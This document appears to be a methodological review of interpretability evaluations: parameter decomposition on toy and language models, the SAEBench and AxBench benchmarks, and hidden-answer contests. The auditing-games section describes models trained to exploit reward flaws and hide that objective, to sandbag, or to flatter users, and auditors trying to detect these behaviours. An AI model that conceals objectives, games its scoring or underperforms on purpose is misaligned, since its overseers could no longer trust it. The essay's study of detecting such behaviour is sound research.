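Both APD and SPD split the compressed-computation model's input weights into 100 pieces, one per input, and their authors counted this as recovering the mechanisms. But SPD's losses should favor that split for almost any weights in this setup, because most inputs are zero and a piece that reads only a zero input can be removed without changing the output. This holds whether the network really shares neurons among 100 functions or exploits the mixing matrix, and probably even if its weights are random. The result shows that the optimization works, which was not guaranteed,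 but it is very weak evidence that the method can separate functions that share neurons.

The APD and SPD papers both reported finding the ground truth of the same toy model, but they disagreed about its output weights. APD split these weights into about 100 pieces, which Braun and colleagues reported as a success. Five months later, SPD found one block of 50 pieces that are always used together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey concluded that APD had been wrong, probably because of a badly chosen number of active components, and wrote that they had originally been "unsure what the ground-truth mechanisms" in these weights were.

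SPD's answer has some independent support. When its authors raised β₃ far enough, the output weights split into roughly one piece per input, but the output error rose. But a reader of the first paper could not have known that this part of the answer key was open to revision.

The correction has also been slow to change practice. The SPD paper cites the follow-up in a footnote as further discussion of how the model may work, but its main text still suggests that the network does better by using several neurons for each function. A year later, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, used the same toy model to show that a variant that needs less compute "rapidly recovers ground-truth". The cross-layer models use the same task and the same kind of random directions, so they probably have the same flaw, although Bhagat and colleagues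 tested only the one-layer version. The results on the superposition model are unaffected.

These findings cannot be expressed as an own-testbed advantage, because APD was not compared with any other method in its first tests, and SPD was compared only with its authors' previous method. The findings weaken the claim that the methods work at all on shared neurons, rather than a claim about how they rank.

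### From toy models to language models

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model for the first time. They had trained the model themselves, and it was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their new version, VPD, weakens the supposedly removable pieces at random and also searches for the combination of weakened pieces that most damages the output. Training makes the decomposition withstand that damage. The final decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and each position in the text needed 205 of them on average.

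With only the important pieces left, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition did worse under the damaging search, which moved the output by a KL divergence of 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is "not at all robust" to the longer search, though they argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

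They also compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer computes. For a given number of active parts, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better. But they had trained VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders on the output of each layer, then scored both by the final predictions, which they concede is arguably unfair. When they matched the training objectives, in an appendix, VPD's clear lead disappeared, although it still performed better than the transcoders on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

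The decomposition may also vary from run to run. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when VPD decomposed this model twice from different random starting points, the best matches between the two runs' pieces had an average cosine of only about 0.5. This can have harmless causes, such as several pieces jointly doing one job that can be divided in many ways, but it makes it harder to regard any one piece as a mechanism of the network.

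Christensen and Smith (2025), who were outside the original team but in frequent contact with it, adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They trained a tiny transformer on a copying task that can only be solved in two steps, and SPD recovered both steps. They note that the ground truth is hard to establish even for this task. The decomposed network gave nearly the same outputs as the original, but its first-layer attention differed noticeably.

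Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, which neither they nor SPD's inventors had designed, using just two sentences about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Removing the pieces tied to a name made the model much less likely to complete the sentence with the right sport. Vigouroux and Sharkey object that with so few sentences, the pieces are arbitrary on all other text. When they ran a similar decomposition on a 12-layer transformer, every piece had heavy side effects elsewhere.

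Their own variant also trains on ordinary text. With it, the researchers found pieces in the 12-layer model that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual Python abbreviations. Swapping the directions these pieces write to made the model swap the two abbreviations, with little effect on other text. This is better evidence than a low reconstruction error, because the training never optimized for swaps and the researchers tried only the two pairs of pieces they had selected beforehand. But they acknowledge that these abbreviations are about the easiest kind of memorized fact to edit.

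Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) at the University of Florida decomposed the largest model so far, Qwen-3-8B, in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They used their own method, which ties each piece to features in the model's activity, because they consider parameter decompositions "otherwise nonunique". Their work therefore advances the general idea of parameter decomposition but doesn't independently test SPD or VPD.

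In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, VPD's developers called the method "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey wrote that it would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to work on the most advanced models, and that its developers would have no known answers to check their work against. Sharkey co-wrote both papers. The two statements are compatible, but the second describes the evidence better.

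### Toy models for debugging

The inventors' best defense is that their toy models were useful for developing the method. APD's shortened components and its sensitivity to settings both showed up on toy models, and SPD was designed to remove these problems. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then built a toy model to check whether SPD would keep producing finer pieces when given room for them. They inserted a matrix that passes two dimensions through unchanged, so the network with five features needs seven pieces. SPD found all seven, while APD failed.

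A later toy model exposed a weakness in SPD's losses. It has 64 small circuits that share layers only 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit is active at a time. Eight circuits can merge into a single piece without raising the importance penalty. VPD's inventors had seen signs of this merging in real decompositions, where one piece did two unrelated jobs, and they added a penalty on pieces that are active too often.

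These failures are informative no matter who built the test, because nobody builds a toy model to make their own method fail. Successes deserve less trust, because a developer who knows the answer can keep adjusting the settings until the method finds it. Debugging also requires knowing the correct answer. A developer who believed that the compressed-computation model had 100 output mechanisms would have treated SPD's better answer as a bug.

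The toy model itself may be repairable. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct path and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalizes large errors much more heavily, so ignoring half the functions is no longer a good strategy. The new network handles all 100 about equally well, and its loss is about 26 times lower than that of the best solution they considered without shared neurons. Each input activates its own group of five to seven neurons. When they moved one input's activity onto another input's group, the network's strongest output became the one for the second input every time.

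They plan to test parameter decomposition on this network. Heimersheim still has a stake in the result, but this time most of the answer is public before the test, so no one can quietly adjust it to fit what a method finds. The test should also include the old network with the mixing matrix and one with random weights. If a method returns the same 100 input pieces for all three, those pieces can't show whether the neurons are shared.

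## SAEBench and AxBench, two benchmarks on real language models

A benchmark on a real language model avoids the doubts about toy networks, but its ground truth is only approximate. Its builders test for concepts that people can label, such as the profession described in a biography. They still choose the concepts, the scores and the settings of every method. The builders of SAEBench and AxBench had also invented some of the methods they compared.

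### Eight metrics and seven types of SAE

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types. They thought most earlier work had relied too much on one criterion, how well an SAE reproduces a model's activity with few active directions. They used eight metrics instead, and several of the researchers had helped develop earlier versions of these metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | SAEBench authors behind an earlier version |
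|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's approximation replaces its activity | None |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a direction well enough to predict which texts activate it | None |
| Sparse probing | How accurately one or a few directions identify a labeled concept | Nanda |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some directions can move Paris to Japan without changing its language | None |
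| Absorption | How far other directions take over from the one that should detect a word's first letter | Chanin, Bloom |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some directions removes dangerous biological knowledge and spares the rest | Farrell, Lau, Conmy |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few directions stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession | Marks, Rager |
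| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the directions for one profession harms the recognition of that profession only | Marks, Rager |

SAEBench's authors also included inventors of five of the seven types of SAE. Nanda had worked on BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka SAEs, and Conmy on JumpReLU and Gated ones. Karvonen, Rager and Marks had proposed P-annealing SAEs, and Karvonen had also coauthored the Matryoshka paper with Nanda. SAEBench cites other people's work for the remaining two types, TopK and the classic SAE.

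Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) when roughly 40 to 200 directions were active at a time. They often lost their lead when more directions were active. Their advantage on SCR disappeared on a smaller language model, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to that model representing the concepts less well.

The author list alone is a poor reason to distrust this result. It includes the inventors of five competing types, who can't all want the same winner, and P-annealing reproduced the model's activity poorly, ahead of only the classic type when few directions were active. Karvonen and colleagues also trained every type on the same text, in the same order and with the same learning rate. This rules out extra tuning for a favorite, although identical settings can still suit one type better than another. A more serious concern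 is that Bussmann and colleagues designed the winner, Matryoshka SAEs, to prevent absorption, which is one of the benchmark's metrics.

### Chanin's three tests of the metrics

In May 2026, Chanin audited most of these metrics, leaving out absorption and unlearning. The first test measured noise. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation s, two SAEs that are each tested once have to differ by about

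3.93 × s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The most precise metric was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that joined SAEBench after publication and uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It needs a difference of less than 0.01. TPP was the noisiest. At the setting that Chanin treats as standard, which deletes ten directions, the SAE scored 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The difference would have to be about 0.039, which is more than the whole score.

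In the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored them at 28 points during training. SCR at the standard setting fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. TPP fell in all four SAEs, but only when the evaluation deleted 50 or more directions. With ten deletions, it rose in all four, so Chanin overstates the result in the introduction by listing this decline among TPP's failures at standard settings.

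SCR and TPP scores fell during the same training runs in which sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's main score all rose, which makes a fault in SCR and TPP more likely. The falling scores don't prove a fault, because training reduces an SAE's approximation error, and the SAE's directions could drift away from the concepts as that error falls.

Chanin also trained four very similar Matryoshka SAEs, each from three random seeds. The SAEs differed only in how many nested levels the training sampled at each step. Chanin then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of SAE, and how much from the seed or the point in training. Only 7 of 34 scores had an SAE share so large that chance would produce it less than once in a thousand tries.

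These seven scores overlap heavily. Three measure the approximation error in slightly different ways, one counts the directions in use, two are settings of sae-probes, and the last comes from RAVEL. Apart from the basic measurements, RAVEL is therefore the only metric from the original paper that clearly distinguished the four SAEs.

The threshold was strict, and about a dozen more scores passed a weaker one that a score would pass by chance about 2% of the time. The four SAEs may also have been almost equally good at representing concepts, in which case a good metric should score them about the same. The warning still matters in practice, because researchers often compare variants this similar. At the standard settings, both SCR and TPP gave a different SAE the top score for each of the three seeds. On the four very different SAEs from the training test, the metrics agreed much better about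 which was best.

### The auditor's own stake

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, whose planted features are known, and adapted sparse probing, SCR and TPP to the synthetic data. A good metric should rank the SAEs roughly by how well they match the planted features.

| Metric | Rank correlation with the true match |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 16 directions, on single features | 0.49 |
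| Sparse probing with 16 directions, on combinations of features | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| TPP with 10 deletions | −0.03 |
| SCR with 10 deletions | 0.65 |
| SCR with 500 deletions | −0.64 |

SCR seems to perform fairly well here at its standard setting, but it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin co-wrote SynthSAEBench, so the audit tested rival benchmarks against Chanin's own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already argued in February that benchmarks on language models are too noisy to show small improvements, and an audit that confirms this makes SynthSAEBench more attractive. Chanin also left out absorption, a metric Chanin had helped invent, explaining that it diagnoses one defect and doesn't measure general quality. This is a fair description, but it means Chanin didn't check one of the metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did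 best.

Chanin measured the noise and did the training runs on real language models, so those results don't depend on SynthSAEBench. They are enough to show that TPP is too noisy for single comparisons and that SCR can fall as training continues, and they also support the figure of 7 out of 34. SCR's low score for the perfect SAE does depend on SynthSAEBench, as does the claim that TPP is unrelated to an SAE's true quality. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench, the benchmark that the audit criticized.

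An experiment in the appendix complicates the advice to avoid SCR and TPP. Chanin took an SAE trained on a real model and shuffled its directions, so that each strength multiplied the wrong one. This severe damage reduced SCR from 0.208 to about zero, TPP to almost nothing, and RAVEL's main score from 0.697 to 0.290. But the sae-probes score, which Chanin found the most reliable, stayed at 0.881 because it uses only the strengths and doesn't measure whether they are matched to the right directions.

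Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs still have the best results on three of the remaining six metrics. One of the three is ordinary sparse probing, on which Karvonen and colleagues found little difference between SAE types. The strongest support for Matryoshka SAEs comes from RAVEL, which other researchers had developed and which held up in Chanin's tests.

### AxBench and the method that lost to prompting

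*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark and a new method, ReFT-r1. The benchmark compares ways to detect a concept in a text and ways to steer a model, which means altering the model's activity so that it writes about the concept. The main tests used lists of 500 concepts and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote example texts. The detection score is the AUC for telling texts with the concept from texts without it. For steering, the altered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), related to the instruction (r) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

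score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so an answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" can't score well, however clearly it expresses the concept.

ReFT-r1 learns one direction w for each concept from 144 example texts, half of which express the concept. If h is the model's activity at some word, the detection score is h · w, with negative values set to zero. During training, the method multiplies w by the average of the highest detection scores, adds the result to the activity throughout the text, and adjusts w to make the model more likely to produce the examples. This trains the same direction for both detecting the concept and making the model express it.

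| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE direction chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction chosen with the 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Asking the model to include the concept steered it much better than ReFT-r1 did. LoReFT and LoRA, which train a small number of added parameters, also steered much better than ReFT-r1, though the same group had earlier invented LoReFT too. Difference in means, which subtracts the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, detected concepts as well as ReFT-r1 did. But ReFT-r1 steered far better than difference in means or SAEs. Wu and colleagues put the result for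 SAEs in their subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*.

AxBench took every concept from the published label of an SAE direction, which favored SAEs in one respect. But a language model had written those labels, and some were wrong or shallow. If a direction responds to the word "bridge" but its label is "famous landmarks", the SAE has to steer toward landmarks with a direction for bridges. ReFT-r1 learned from texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the label, so a wrong label did not put it at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels partly caused the SAEs' poor scores.

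The detection test also favored methods that could train on the examples, because GPT-4o-mini had written both the training texts and many of the test texts. A method that only counted words scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough to get most of the answers right. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose SAE directions, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

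### Better directions for steering with SAEs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) report in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that a direction that detects a concept well may be useless for evoking it. One direction responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school". Another hardly responded to its associated words in the input, but amplifying it by the right amount made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

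They therefore chose directions by their effect on the output. They found the words most closely associated with each direction, amplified the direction once on the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the best of those words became. Directions that scored well on this test rarely scored well as detectors. This could explain why choosing directions with the 144 examples improved detection but not steering in AxBench.

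| Steering method, on the larger Gemma-2 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only directions with a strong effect on the output | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

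Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but a good part of it appeared in their rerun, before they selected anything. Selection raised the rerun's score by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun scored higher than the original because they sampled different instructions or because language models are unstable judges. They also used another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The choice of instructions can matter, since *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that AxBench scores differ significantly between text, code and math concepts, perhaps because the instructions for each came from different sources.

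The two papers also describe different ways of averaging. Wu and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each answer, while Arad and colleagues averaged each of the three grades over several answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one fluent answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2), and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept (0, 2, 2). Both answers score 0 under the first method. The second method averages the grades to 1, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.2. Averaging first cannot lower the result, so it may explain some of the improvement.

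Arad and colleagues copied the scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting from AxBench, so only the SAEs benefited from the new procedure. They also seem to have averaged only over the directions that passed the selection, while Wu and colleagues scored the other methods on all the concepts. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer toward a concept whose direction failed the selection. The correction therefore has the same weakness as the original comparison, except that the extra effort now goes to the SAEs.

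In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) had similar success with better labels. They matched SAE directions to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the 50 best matches that also passed a test of their effect on the output. These directions steered almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen picked concepts for which the SAE had a good direction, while LoRA was tested on whatever concepts were on AxBench's list.

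They also tuned the steering strength separately for each direction, and they say Wu and colleagues used one strength for all directions. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so a failure to tune it probably doesn't explain the SAEs' low scores. Tuning still matters, because Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) find in *Look Before You Steer* that directions differ widely in how much amplification they need. The choice of direction seems to have been the bigger problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the directions whose activity correlates best with a behavior are not the best ones for steering.

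LoRA, like SAEs, could do better than it did in AxBench. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), it scored 0.914 on the smaller Gemma-2, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. The researchers tried four learning rates and used AxBench's judge with its instructions unchanged. Other differences in the setup may have contributed, but the result suggests that Wu and colleagues had undertuned LoRA. If so, it is less impressive than it seemed that SAEs came close to LoRA's old score.

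Prompting still leads SAEs. Even the best SAE result from Arad and colleagues is only about half of prompting's score in AxBench, despite the more generous averaging. Prompting's lead over fine-tuning on the smaller model is now doubtful, because prompting scored only about 0.7 there. It is also unclear whether ReFT-r1 or SAEs steer better. To find out, someone would have to test both on the same concepts and instructions with the same judge, and use the 144 examples to choose the SAE direction that steers best instead of the one that detects best.

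### What a loss by the authors' own method shows

AxBench presents its authors' new method as good but not the best, which none of the 57 papers in Norel and colleagues' survey did. Wu and colleagues could have left out prompting and fine-tuning and declared their method the winner. Instead, they said in the abstract that prompting won, which is good evidence that they reported their results honestly.

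ReFT-r1's loss to prompting is much weaker evidence that the benchmark was neutral, because it shows only that any advantage the design gave ReFT-r1 was too small to close the gap. Suppose that training on examples from the same source as the test, or some other feature of the design, added 0.2 to ReFT-r1's steering score. ReFT-r1 still lost to prompting by 0.35 with that bonus, but without it, its lead over SAEs would be about 0.18 instead of 0.38.

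Losing to prompting also did Wu and colleagues little harm. They presented ReFT-r1 as a way of working directly on a model's activity, with "interpretability advantages that prompting lacks". Its direct competitors were SAEs and other methods of that kind, and it beat all of them at steering. A loss would have hurt the SAEBench team even less. Karvonen had helped to invent both p-annealing, which did poorly, and the Matryoshka SAE, which came out ahead. A team that has invented five of the seven competing types will probably see one of them win and another lose, whether or not the benchmark is biased.

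A tie or a loss is stronger evidence that a benchmark is neutral when the competitor is one the authors needed to beat. In AxBench's detection test, ReFT-r1 scored 0.938, while difference in means, the simplest method of its kind, scored 0.942 with one subtraction and no training. The gap wasn't statistically significant, so ReFT-r1 had no advantage even though Wu and colleagues had built the test and trained ReFT-r1 for this task.

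## Interpretability tests that separate the builder from the solver

The people who built SAEBench and AxBench also entered their own methods, so readers can judge the benchmarks' neutrality only from which methods won and lost. A contest can separate building the test from solving it by having one group hide something in a network or dataset and another group try to find it. Interpretability researchers have organized several such contests since 2024, but the degree of separation between the two groups has varied widely.

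### Planted flaws in an image classifier

A trojan is a flaw that someone deliberately trains into a network, so that a particular trigger makes it go wrong. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest for which Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used an image classifier with 16 trojans. One of them often makes the network answer "cicada" when a picture contains a fork. All five entries came from other institutions.

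The contestants knew the triggers of 12 trojans and had to produce ten images or captions for each that would help other people identify the trigger. A hundred online workers then chose from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. Jieun Yun's team beat this record with a modified version of a method that Casper had helped develop. But because the team already knew the triggers, it could have adjusted the method until the output showed them clearly.

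The other four triggers were secret, which made them a better test. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson of Oxford named all four, and two other teams named three. The remaining contestant used another of Casper's methods and named only one.

Both entries that found all four triggers compared the flawed network with an untampered one. That works for a planted flaw, but when a network picks up a flaw in ordinary training, there is no clean copy to compare it with. The secret triggers were also all everyday objects, such as a spoon and a carrot. Triggers that change the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture, remained hard to find even when contestants knew them.

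### Do the benchmark's authors win on MIB?

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests methods on ordinary language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a group of 23 people from about a dozen institutions, kept part of the test data private. Since nobody knows these models' true circuits, the private data contain unseen prompts and not a hidden answer. For circuits, the basic measure is

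f = (score of the circuit − score with every part disabled) / (score of the whole model − score with every part disabled)

where the score is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one. The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes and summarizes it in two ways. The performance score is the area under the curve of f, so it rewards circuits that favor the right answer. The distance score is the area between the curve and 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the whole model, and lower is better.

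Methods by MIB's authors lead on both of its tracks. The best circuit finder on average was a version of EAP-IG that Michael Hanna and Yonatan Belinkov, both MIB authors, developed with a colleague. It also did well when Tan and colleagues reran it on InterpBench, so its win probably isn't just a product of MIB. But on a network that Mueller and colleagues trained with a known circuit, this version had an AUC of only 0.71. Plain EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on the replacement signal, and another version of EAP-IG scored 0.81.

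The other track tests how well methods find where a model stores a variable, such as the country a city is in. The winner was distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger, one of MIB's two lead authors, had helped invent. DAS learns directions that maximize the benchmark's own measure, which is how reliably swapping the activity along those directions between two prompts changes the output as expected. SAEs learn their directions without information about the variable, so they had a much harder task. Mueller and colleagues call the result unsurprising and treat DAS as a target for the other methods.

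### Outsiders on the same benchmark

Later that year, a shared task opened MIB to other researchers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams. Two of the teams shared eight of their nine members, so the field was smaller than the team count suggests. A third team included two of the organizers, Arad and Belinkov.

The organizers single out this third team's entry for its especially strong distance scores. But in their own table, the entry did better than the version of EAP-IG that did best on the known circuit on two of nine combinations of model and task, equally well on three and worse on four. In the worst case, it scored 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.13.

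An outside team led by Philipp Mondorf had the best performance scores. On the three combinations it entered, it scored 2.43, 1.88 and 1.19, while the EAP-IG version that had led the original benchmark scored 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16. The team averaged the results of four methods, two of which were versions of EAP-IG. Most of the same people also extended DAS and beat the original by 9 to 12 percentage points at finding facts about cities in one model.

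These results are evidence against a crude bias toward the authors, because outsiders beat them. They are weaker evidence that the scores are neutral, because the winning entries built on the authors' methods. Hidden prompts also can't fix a flaw in the score. The organizers warn that a flexible enough extension of DAS might learn to create a variable the model doesn't use, and the test would still reward it.

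### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behavior into a language model and other teams investigate the model without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The game included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often the auditors would raise a false alarm.

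In the final game of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), three or four people built five models, only some of which sandbagged (hid how capable they were). Another three or four people, the solvers, had to identify which ones did. A referee enforced the rules, including a fixed standard for winning. After 160 person-hours, the solvers had classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than tossing a coin would get right on average.

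The two teams later worked together on methods that might have won. Several looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues discount these successes because everyone knew the answers by then. They also point out that one team of solvers and ten models, including those from an earlier practice game, are too few to estimate how reliable any method is.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in language models, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the models not to confess, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behavior, and another language model judged whether any of them was right.

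With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write many different plain-text openings, which the model being tested then continues. The next two tools also used a helper model, and Sheshadri and colleagues had built all three helper versions for this paper. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. But six of the eleven authors had also created Petri, an older auditing tool, and with it the agent succeeded in only 30.9% of runs, less than with chat alone.

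The winning tool suited one of the two ways of planting a behavior. Half of the models were trained on documents describing their behavior, so it makes sense that they would reveal it when continuing a text. On these models the tool reached 87% or 83%, depending on how they were trained not to confess. The other half were trained on example conversations. On those with the more effective training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

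Sheshadri and colleagues also refined their tools on 12 models that seem to be among the 56 in the results. This probably didn't decide the ranking, because none of the models behind the 83% were among the 12. They say their results depend on the type of training and ask others to test on several types.

Outsiders have since checked some of these models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller versions by a preregistered rule. A model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The other six may have the behavior in a weaker form, but a tool that fails to find it in them isn't necessarily wrong.

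### Contests with outside builders

Cadenza Labs' lie-detection contest, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), came closest to keeping every role separate. Nine independent teams created datasets of true and false statements by language models, and other teams wrote programs to detect the lies. The organizers ran these programs on hidden data and ranked them by average AUC. Thirty teams signed up and 19 made submissions, according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part.

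The contest was meant to measure how much looking inside a model helps. On the validation data, looking inside helped very little. EleutherAI's detector reached an AUC of 0.926 from the text alone and 0.945 with access to the model's internals. A team from Groningen overtook it on the last day with about 0.95 and 0.97. These scores are less trustworthy than those on the hidden data, since teams could resubmit every 30 minutes and keep whatever worked. One of the two validation sets was also too easy. A language model that simply read the conversation and gave a verdict, used as a baseline, had an AUC of 0.96 on it from the start.

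*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2026 contest, which uses language models that other people had entered in a mathematics competition. The organizers planted nothing in them. Contestants get a problem that a model solved and predict whether it would also solve altered versions. The organizers find the correct answer by running the model on those versions. They planned about 240 test cases, based on 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, and they run all submissions on their own servers without internet access. Submissions closed on October 25, and the Fields Model Initiative's website for the challenge lists the workshop for December 11, 2026.

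This removes the doubt about planted flaws, because the people who trained the models weren't building an interpretability test. But the ground truth is a fact about behavior, so a program could do well by detecting when a model's confidence is low, without identifying any mechanism. One of the organizers' baselines does roughly this and was right 69% of the time on a sample, compared with 58% for a baseline that reads the model's activity directly.

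The table compares the tests by whether builders and solvers were different people, whether they worked separately, and whether the test was independent of the methods' assumptions.

| Test | Different people | Separate organizations | Independent assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier contest | Yes | Yes | Partly, since winners could use a clean copy |
| MIB | No | No | No, DAS optimizes the score |
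| BlackboxNLP shared task | Except for one team | Mostly | No, same scores as MIB |
| The two human auditing games | Yes | No, each was one joint project | Mostly, since builders tried to fool the solvers |
| AuditBench | No, but the AI auditor didn't know the answer | No | Partly, the best tool fits one type of training |
| Aletheia's Quest | Yes | Yes | No, one definition of lying for everyone |
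| AIMO challenge | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but tests prediction only |

None of these tests can measure the own-testbed advantage, because none ran several groups' methods on one another's testbeds.

### A design that would measure it

The following design extends the crossed experiment of Nießl and colleagues from published papers to new tests:

1. Each group submits its method as a finished program, with its own choice of settings and a rule for any setting that depends on the data. The organizers publish a digital fingerprint of the program, which would reveal any later change.
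2. Only then does anyone generate testbeds. Each group builds one, and at least two groups without a competing method build others based on different beliefs about how networks work.
3. The builders give the correct answers to a referee. The other groups don't see them until the end.
4. Before the first run, the organizers fix one main score, the treatment of failed runs and the number of repetitions.
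5. The organizers run every program on every testbed and publish all the scores, even if a group would like to withdraw.

Most of these steps have been tried somewhere. For *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), researchers froze their lie detector and its test protocol in this way before they read any test data from Aletheia's Quest. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) describes a 2016 contest on estimating treatment effects in which statisticians went further. Each team wrote a single program, and the organizers ran it on 7,700 datasets the team had never seen.

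The rule about settings matters because two groups got opposite rankings of SAEs on the same synthetic data, possibly due to differences in how they trained them. If every method's inventors supply its settings, nobody can blame a loss on a rival's poor choice of settings. Fixing the score matters because the BlackboxNLP organizers found no clear winner on circuits; the best method seemed to depend on the score.

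### Nine scores from three groups

Suppose that groups A, B and C each contribute a method and a testbed, and the organizers get these invented scores:

| | A's testbed | B's testbed | C's testbed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's method | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.750 |
| B's method | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.753 |
| C's method | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.740 |

The three scores on the diagonal, where the method and the testbed come from the same group, average (0.90 + 0.88 + 0.85)/3 = 0.877. The other six average 0.683. The own-testbed advantage is the difference, about 0.19.

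As with two groups, each score combines the method's quality, the testbed's easiness and, on the diagonal, the bonus a. Each method and each testbed appears in one of the three diagonal scores and two of the six others, so it makes up a third of both averages. If A's method improved by 0.06 on every testbed, both averages would rise by 0.02 (0.06/3 on the diagonal and 2 × 0.06/6 off it). If C made its testbed harder and all three methods lost 0.06 on it, both averages would fall by 0.02. Subtracting the off-diagonal average from the diagonal average therefore cancels quality and easiness and leaves only a. The table must be complete, because a missing score would give some method or testbed more weight in one average than in the other.

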